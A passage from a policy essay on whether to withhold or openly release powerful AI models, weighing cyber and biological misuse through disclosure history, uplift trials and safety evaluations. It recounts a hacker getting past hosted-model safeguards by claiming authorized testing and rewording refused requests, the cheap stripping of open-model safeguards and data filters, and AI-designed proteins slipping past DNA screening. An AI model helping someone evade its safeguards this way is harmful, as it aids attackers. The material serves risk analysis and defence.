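The account comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but OpenAI confirms the main point. OpenAI, whose models had caused the breach during a test, said Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI staff made contact. Hugging Face did not name the providers that had refused. ORF Middle East, a policy institute, identifies one of the models as Anthropic's Fable 5, but Hugging Face's disclosure does not confirm this. Nobody has compared GLM-5.2 with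 other ways of doing the analysis, so the time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate.

The case supports the delay premise more directly than any of the calculations, because a restriction delayed the defender but not the attacker, which was a set of OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards. Still, the obstacle was a filter that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face only needed a reasonably capable model that would read the file, and GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier. That is a good reason to want some capable open models, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of Mythos.

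Hugging Face was similarly modest, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a tested model ready on their own computers before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, he said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the organization SaferAI, called this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue may be right about companies with Hugging Face's skills, but few hospitals could have done what its team did that week.

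### Trusted access for vetted defenders

A developer can also reduce the harm of withholding by giving defenders a less restricted model after checking their identity and purpose. Glasswing works this way. It has grown to about 150 organizations, all by invitation, according to ORF Middle East. OpenAI has an equivalent program.

ORF Middle East objects that nobody can list the victims of future attacks in advance. By its account, Glasswing accepted cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face counted as neither. OpenAI invited Hugging Face into its own program after the breach, which will not help the next company. The institute adds that such programs barely reach developing countries, so a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever is publicly available. It concludes that most countries should build their defenses on open models.

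This objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. Giving the model to a short list of participants can be enough for finding flaws in shared software such as OpenSSL, because the hospital in Nairobi gets the same patch as everybody else without using the model. A short list works much worse for investigating a break-in or searching a company's private code, because each organization has to do that work itself, and it has to start investigating a break-in immediately.

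Commey suggests two ways to cover emergencies. Important organizations could keep a vetted model on their own computers, whether or not the public can download it. Alternatively, a provider could have an emergency mode that lifts its filters for an identified investigator working on a particular case, with everything recorded and reviewed afterward. A provider could offer this mode to far more organizations than it would trust with permanent access. But criminals would try to get in with stolen identities, and investigators would still have to send the provider stolen passwords and other secrets, which Hugging Face was glad to avoid.

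Vetting also helps only if attackers can't talk their way past a hosted model's ordinary safeguards, and some can. According to Uren, in more than 1,000 sessions with the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of the rules and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker claimed to be carrying out authorized security tests, and when a model objected, he reworded the request less aggressively. Uren observes that legitimate testing and criminal hacking often look the same unless one knows who is asking and why. Within a few months, filters stopped a legitimate investigator and let this hacker through, and checking identities would probably have helped in both cases.

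### Is withholding already pointless?

In June, Uren argued that open models had made the debate about withholding Mythos moot, because routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He believes that by then the hacker could have done the same work with Qwen 3.6, which runs on a local computer. He calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and thinks governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on preparing for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos on their desk.

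Uren is probably right about routine hacking, although nobody has tested the claim about Qwen. His argument was premature for the most advanced abilities. A month later, the joint test of Kimi K3 found that the open model performed far below the best hosted ones, and an attacker trying to build the most serious kind of browser exploit would have noticed the difference. Mozilla also had time to use Mythos on Firefox while no open model was known to come close to it at building exploits. By October, Uren's argument applied much better to Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 was available to anyone, but it did not yet apply to GPT-6 Astra.

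GLM-5.3 also provides a rough test of how much harm withholding had prevented. Some weeks after its release, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had been an open-weight model in April, because a model of about that ability was now public and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported break-ins, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits that he is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He still expects existing trouble to accelerate more than he expects a sudden collapse.

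Black October does not settle the matter either way. Defenders and attackers both had better tools by then, including hosted ones, and a flood of newly disclosed vulnerabilities partly reflects people finding and fixing them. Lambert does not trace the break-ins to GLM-5.3. Even so, an open-weight Mythos in April would have started the same rush of repairs about four months earlier, without the fixes that Glasswing's participants made in the meantime.

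The evidence therefore partly supports the delay premise. Withholding a model does little to stop a capable state, and it can leave a small company worse off than its attackers. It delays opportunistic attackers for longer, but currently only until the next strong open model is released. The defenders it helps most are the large, well-staffed ones that a developer is likely to invite to use the model.

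## Why biological harm does not follow the software pattern

Defenders in the cyber cases protected things that people had built and could change. Mozilla rewrote the faulty parts of Firefox, and even a hospital with an outdated scanner can eventually buy a new one. A biological attack exploits the human body, which nobody can redesign. The five premises therefore need testing again in biology, starting with what would count as a patch.

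### Susceptibility, vaccines and distribution

In biology, the closest equivalent of a software vulnerability is people's susceptibility to a disease. A vaccine or drug is the closest equivalent of a patch, and installing it means administering it to people.

COVID-19 shows how long it takes to develop a vaccine even when the work goes unusually well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had designed its vaccine. On December 2, Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to have completed large trials. By then countries had reported nearly 1.5 million deaths. Most of the year went to testing vaccines in tens of thousands of people and preparing to manufacture them. An AI model that speeds up vaccine design would therefore save little time, because design is already quick.

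Distribution took longer still. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in Africa were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, while millions of people in richer countries refused the vaccine. A health service has to persuade each person to be vaccinated, and for some diseases it has no vaccine to offer. Researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine for about 40 years.

Infections can also spread far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm. Malicious software can do this too, as WannaCry did, but organizations with backups could wipe their computers and restore their data, while deaths from a disease can't be undone. Some biological agents, such as anthrax and toxins, don't normally pass from person to person, however, so an attack with them could be terrible without becoming a pandemic.

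### The five premises in biology

Wide access brings more people to study pathogens, and their work produces warnings, tests and treatments, so the premise that more inspection improves security holds to some extent. But the research itself can do harm. A programmer can repeatedly crash a test copy of OpenSSL without hurting anyone, whereas incidents at three laboratories holding the SARS virus infected six people in 2003 and 2004, according to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*.

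Depletion, which means permanently removing flaws until few are left, works much less well in biology than in software. A vaccine protects against one disease, often only until the virus changes or immunity fades, and an attacker can choose a different one. The eradication of smallpox, which the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980 after a worldwide vaccination campaign, is the closest biology has come to removing a flaw for good. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so most people alive today would have no protection if someone brought the virus back.

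The assumption that defenders can repair a weakness once they find it fails for new diseases, as COVID-19 showed. The defensive benefits of open models therefore don't carry over from software to biology, because they depend on such repairs. A hospital engineer can ask a scanner's manufacturer for a patch, but a doctor who learns from a model that her patients would be susceptible to an altered virus can do very little until someone develops a treatment.

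AI models can help develop treatments, but mainly when research laboratories and drug companies use them. This weakens the delay premise. A developer can vet a few hundred laboratories far more easily than every organization that runs a computer, and everyone else benefits from a new vaccine without using the model that helped design it. Restricting a dangerous biological model should therefore hinder defenders less than restricting a model that finds software flaws, although laboratories in poorer countries might well have trouble getting access.

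A restriction would come too late for some tools because they are already openly available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of these, 61.5 percent were fully open source, which is about 14 percent of all the highest-performing tools.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on borrowed arguments

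In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that obscurity protects nobody.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether these arguments hold outside software. They asked whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge without publication, and whether each could use it. They also asked how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to distribute. The answers for a software flaw are quite different from those for research on making a dangerous virus.

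| Question | A software flaw | Research on making a dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Quite likely, since flaws are plentiful | Less likely, if it took a scientific discovery |
| Could attackers use it? | Sometimes at once, with a ready-made exploit | Only with laboratory skill, materials and time |
| Could defenders find a solution? | Usually, often within weeks | Sometimes, but not yet for HIV |
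| Could the solution reach everyone? | Often, by automatic update | Slowly, and only if people accept it |

The need for laboratory skill makes publication less dangerous in biology, while the other three answers make it more dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe offer no formula for weighing these factors, and the balance depends heavily on who the attackers are. They argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not have made it. A state weapons program may not need the paper, and a complete beginner can't use it. If AI supplies some of the skill that beginners lack, more of them will enter this zone.

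For openness to improve security, knowledge of an attack also has to be useful for defense. A good description of a software flaw usually shows a programmer what to correct. But as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Biology falls between the two, because knowing how a virus causes disease can help scientists treat it, though often only after years of further work.

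They also reject a common form of the marginal-risk argument, that publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want their whole field to do, because otherwise each laboratory can excuse its own release by pointing to the next laboratory's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that small increases in marginal risk from open-weight models can add up to a large one.

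Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases. GPT-2 was probably not one of those cases. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Supporters of openness can accept that attackers gain at first and still expect defenders to win in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, worked out when this should happen. In their model of software, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each at random. The attacker is then left with, on average,

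A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90 |
| 300 | 210 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 700 | 210 |
| 900 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker until each side is finding half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. The model leaves out new flaws, but Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the pattern holds under more realistic assumptions.

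The software pattern appears whenever four conditions hold. First, a defender can stop an attack at any weak point he fully covers. Second, he can cover every weak point if he invests enough. Third, if he invests less than that, he leaves gaps that the attacker can use. Fourth, the attack fails if it is stopped at every weak point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can ever cover every path an incoming missile might take, because its interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would get in each other's way. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles, the ship fires one interceptor at each, and four out of five interceptors hit. Two missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through, so in this case more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

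They left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that biology is closer to the missiles than to the software. Identifying a dangerous virus protects nobody until there is a vaccine or drug, so covering every weak point would mean having one ready for each possible agent, including agents that don't exist yet. The exception would be a defense that works against many agents.

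*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls biotechnology a particularly offense-dominant field, one that favors attackers. It warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. If so, Zuckerberg's assurance that defenders will have more computing power and sometimes better models is much less reassuring in biology. But the paper's view is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI has increased biological risk so far.

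### Why biological attacks are rare

Even if biology heavily favors attackers, there have been few serious biological attacks, partly because they are difficult to carry out. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried several times to attack people with biological agents. Investigators have not linked any deaths to these attempts, whereas the nerve gas the cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

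Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still serious obstacles for beginners. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, so people learn it by practice and rarely write it down. Writing a phishing email requires no laboratory skill, equipment or regulated materials. These obstacles are good evidence that information alone is seldom enough, but they may be shrinking. An October 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), observed that partial automation and AI tools may spread some of these skills more widely, though it called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested.

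Few people seem to want mass harm, either. Ransomware makes money, but someone who starts an epidemic has no obvious way to profit from it and might kill his own family. The risk depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose that defenses and practical difficulties stop 99 of every 100 serious attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds in a decade is then about 2 percent if there are two attempts and 63 percent if there are 100.

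This is a good reason not to treat every biology student as a threat, but the expected harm could still be large. If a successful attack would kill ten million people, a 2 percent chance of one amounts to 200,000 expected deaths. AI might also raise that chance by letting more people try and making each attempt more likely to succeed.

Openness can also save lives directly. When the genome of the COVID-19 virus appeared online, vaccine developers around the world could start within days, without waiting for China to send samples. Vetting each laboratory first would have delayed them. But the virus was already spreading, so publishing its genome gave attackers little they couldn't have got from nature. Publishing a way to make a more dangerous virus is riskier because it could give attackers a virus they couldn't find in nature.

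### Defenses against many diseases at once

The best reason for optimism is that some defenses don't depend on knowing the disease in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions reducing transmission indoors, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and improving disease surveillance. These defenses resemble OpenBSD's protections against memory errors.

Even a partial defense can have a large effect on a contagious disease. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others on average. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection produces about 9,500 new cases. If cleaner air and good masks prevent 40 percent of transmissions, each person infects 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round produces about 58. If they prevent more than 60 percent, the outbreak dies out.

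These measures could also give researchers time to develop a vaccine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now treats society's resilience to misuse as its own research area, partly because the misuse of open-weight models is so hard to prevent.

However, someone has to pay for the ventilation in millions of schools, offices and hospitals, and the buildings that need it most may get it last. Better defenses would make an open release less dangerous, but they are not a benefit of the release, because they do not require open models. A government can clean the air in its schools whether or not anyone publishes a model's weights.

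### Repairing DNA screening software

Part of biosecurity is software, including the programs that DNA makers use for synthesis screening. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI-designed proteins could get past them. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they produced digital codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and that the programs did not consistently catch them.

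The next steps were very close to coordinated disclosure. The Tech (2025) reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read an early version of the paper and advised Horvitz and his colleagues against distributing it. The researchers worked with the makers of the screening programs, who wrote and installed patches while the project was still under way. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* only afterward, on October 2, 2025. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the patched programs caught on average 97 percent of the variants most likely to still work.

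The software pattern worked here because only a few makers produced the programs, they could test each fix on stored sequences, and DNA companies wanted the fixes. But "most likely to still work" was a computer's prediction. A software researcher often proves that a flaw is real by building a working exploit. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises against the biological equivalent, since making a dangerous agent, or even part of one, could be a crime whatever the researcher's intentions. Biosecurity specialists therefore often have to judge both the danger and the fix on weaker evidence.

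The patch also improved screening but did not make people any less susceptible. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that screening programs look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting which new proteins would be dangerous remains a significant challenge.

### Locks and other things that are hard to patch

Some security flaws outside biology are also hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings. He wrote that no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of replacing the system. Publishing a flaw is normal in computer security, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe use this dispute to show how each field's disclosure habits reflect what it can repair. Mechanical locks can't receive software updates, and an old industrial controller won't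 get any if its manufacturer has closed.

Publication is usually reasonable when defenders can make a fix and install it quickly, as they can in a browser. The same is true of a DNA screening program, even though it guards against biological harm. Publication becomes risky when defenders can't fix the weakness quickly, and a contagious disease adds the danger that one failure will harm people everywhere.

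### When secrecy backfires

Biologists have argued for decades about publishing dangerous results. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) discusses what philosophers call information hazards, the risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper does not treat secrecy as always safer.

Their best example is botulinum toxin, a very powerful poison. In 2013 researchers reported what seemed to be a new type that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. This also kept other scientists from developing a treatment or checking the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

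In another case, Australian researchers found that an altered mouse virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary one. Critics thought the result should have stayed private because the virus is related to smallpox. Other experts thought publication helped the field by showing that a vaccine might not be enough and by prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues consider disclosure harder to justify here than for the toxin, because the worst outcome would be a catastrophe for civilization rather than a new weapon of terror.

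Lewis and colleagues recommend sharing information in whatever way gives responsible people the greatest advantage over dangerous ones. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it already. But if they are many and unskilled, it could remove an obstacle that many of them would never have overcome. Public warnings can also give people ideas, and Lewis and colleagues cite evidence that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own program.

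### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, showed that the bird flu virus H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. H5N1 rarely infects people, but of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections by 2018, 454 died. Those figures probably overstate the fatality rate, because people with mild infections often go untested. But a flu that spreads easily can kill many people even at a much lower rate. The 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 percent.

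Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. The board's members exchanged hundreds of emails over five and a half weeks and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21, they advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

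The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. They agreed in principle to the cuts if the government found a way to give the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 decided this was impractical.

The board met again in March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections. The majority now thought the papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. They expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and feared that withholding them would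 damage the international cooperation that flu monitoring depends on.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do harm immediately. They also doubted the benefit, because flu monitoring at the time was too slow to detect a highly contagious strain before it had spread. This second objection concerns the repair premise, since a warning helps people much less if they can't act on it in time. In April the US government accepted the majority's advice. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers since, though that is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

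In coordinated disclosure, a delay normally ends with a patch. The months of delay over H5N1 gave the board better information, but they would not have produced a vaccine for everyone, and the controversy drew worldwide attention to the research. The board wanted institutions to identify such problems before researchers did the work.

The majority and the dissenters also saw a critical need for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them. No such system existed in 2012, so in practice the board had to choose between giving the details to everyone and withholding them from nearly everyone.

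## What trials show about AI and biological misuse

The advisers in the H5N1 dispute had to judge, without an experiment, how much the published details would help someone do harm. Researchers can partly measure how much AI would help. They give beginners harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous kind, let half of them use AI, and count how many in each group succeed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

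*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with was harmless.

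Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three core tasks. AI gave no visible advantage on that measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Most of the other results leaned slightly toward AI. In the task of growing living cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

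The participants' chat records suggest why the gain was small. The models were good at step-by-step instructions for routine work but often gave wrong answers when a task called for specific genetic sequences or materials. Beginners often miss such mistakes, which an expert might have caught. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were about as likely to request the wrong ones. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

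It is hard to tell how many failures the wrong advice caused. METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, listed this as an unsolved problem in such trials, because finding the errors requires reading hundreds of pages of conversation.

### What nine successes can rule out

The main result depends on nine people. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

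Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The results clearly exclude a gain of nearly 22 percentage points, but not the relative gain the trial was designed to find. That gain, a ratio of 2.15, is well inside the interval because the work turned out to be much harder for everyone than expected.

By the researchers' own calculation, if AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have detected it only 36 percent of the time. To detect a rise from p₁ to p₂ nine times in ten, using the same kind of one-sided test, each group needs roughly

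n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, that is about 350 in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. METR puts the cost of their trial at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $9 million, which the big AI companies could easily pay between them.

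The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. They fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" better than undergraduates do.

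Experts and practiced forecasters had expected beginners to succeed 12 percent of the time without AI and 27 percent with it, overestimating both the beginners' success and how much AI would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. These are only opinions, but they suggest that respondents see beginners' lack of laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

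### Beginners working at a computer

The same generation of models helped a great deal with desk work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

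The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were also small. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI, and another 47, who had studied science and could program, mostly did one task each. Everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Still, the interval is far from 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

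The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. The beginners evidently didn't get all they could from the models, so people with more practice might gain more. Despite the models' ordinary safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Both studies can be right, because laboratory work requires more than correct answers. Suppose half of all beginners fail at planning an experiment, and nine in ten of the rest fail at carrying it out, so 5 percent succeed overall. Now suppose AI reduces planning failures from 50 percent to 10 percent but doesn't help people carry out the experiment. A test of planning alone would show success rising from 50 percent to 90 percent, but overall success would rise only from 5 percent to 9 percent. Among 77 people, that is an increase from about four successes to seven, which a trial could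 easily miss.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill gives. In 2024 RAND reported that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that models can already guide a motivated user toward a weapon, and that people place too much trust in the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of Hong and colleagues' results gives some support to the claim about tacit knowledge. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, although biologists usually learn this from a mentor and the researchers had expected it to be difficult. But very few participants completed the whole sequence of tasks, which is evidence against the claim.

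Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies have also given alarming accounts. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), relaying New York Times reporting, Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one model answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman's account is good evidence that safeguards failed, but weaker evidence of uplift, because he is an expert who can tell which answers are useful, and nobody compared him with someone using only a library.

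### Open models without their safeguards

The trials used hosted models. Assessing open-weight models requires finding out how capable they are at biology and how well their safeguards hold.

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, tested several open-weight models with her team in 2026. She said in an interview that their abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She thought many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its safeguards. She gave no scores in the interview, so "comparable" could still mean a gap of several months, like the one AISI measured on cyber tasks.

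Guerra also said getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still face the practical obstacles that have helped keep biological attacks rare. Researchers can't safely test the whole path, so they test pieces of it. In August, Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed."

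Models differ widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests, even before anyone tampers with them. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports a test of 52 open and closed models. Refusal rates ranged from below 10 percent to almost 100 percent. A high rate is real protection for a hosted model, but for an open model it mainly describes how the model responds to users who haven't modified it.

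### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain a published model but could not build a comparable one. They produced one version for biology and one for hacking, and kept both private. They compared both versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with three Chinese open models.

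| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of retraining | Large on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight, and possibly due to chance |
| Compared with o3 | About equal on SecureBio's tests, and worse on all but one of OpenAI's | Worse |
| Compared with human experts | Better on one set of written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human comparison |
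| Compared with other open models | Slightly better overall | Not tested |

Retraining helped less with hacking than with biology. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and extra hacking training didn't fix those. None of the models got through the simulated networks without hints. In biology, retraining removed refusals that had kept the model from sharing what it already knew, and web search gave it access to more.

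A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions fell short of "High" in both fields. They also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI had an interest in releasing its own product, but it involved SecureBio in the testing and published results that others could criticize.

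This conclusion quickly became dated. By July 2025 OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. If open models lag behind hosted ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, some probably reached that level during 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach it.

Few developers do comparable testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation for models that anyone can modify, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

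### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also filter hazardous biology out of the training data, as Zuckerberg suggested to Patel. This safeguard is meant to keep working after release, because removing a model's refusals does not expose material it never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also measured how hard it was to undo a filter that had greatly reduced what language models of 6.9 billion parameters knew about dangerous biology. A few hundred steps of further training can often undo safeguards that a developer adds after training, but restoring the filtered knowledge took up to 10,000 steps, on about 305 million words and word fragments. That makes filtering the most durable safeguard yet found for open-weight models.

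Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The main obstacles are assembling suitable data and knowing how to train a model, which some would-be attackers can't do. But one skilled person could undo the filter and post the resulting model for everyone else, as people already do with models that no longer refuse requests.

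OpenAI's data filter for gpt-oss was fairly mild, roughly halving several sources of biological data, and it made little difference. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been cut in the same way.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, then tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of natural proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Scientists use these models to predict how a protein will behave. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with and without proteins from viruses, and compared how well they could predict the effects of mutations.

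Filtering initially worked as intended. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore became more effective in larger models, while barely affecting harmless uses. However, most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the filter made almost no difference for some other viral families.

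The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, and the models recovered almost all of the lost ability. Restoring the most expensive ability, filling in missing parts of a viral protein's sequence, cost between $47 and $79 in the largest model. The extra training made the models slightly worse at other proteins, which wouldn't matter to someone interested only in viruses. The cost rose with the size of the model, but it would have to rise several thousandfold to deter the kind of attacker OpenAI imagined.

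Filtering therefore seems worth doing to keep casual users from stumbling on dangerous help, and it costs developers little. But it shouldn't persuade a developer that an otherwise dangerous model is safe to publish. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a newer technique that concentrates the hazardous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. This would let a company publish the reduced version and give the complete one to vetted laboratories, so vaccine researchers could still use a model with that knowledge.

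### Biological design tools

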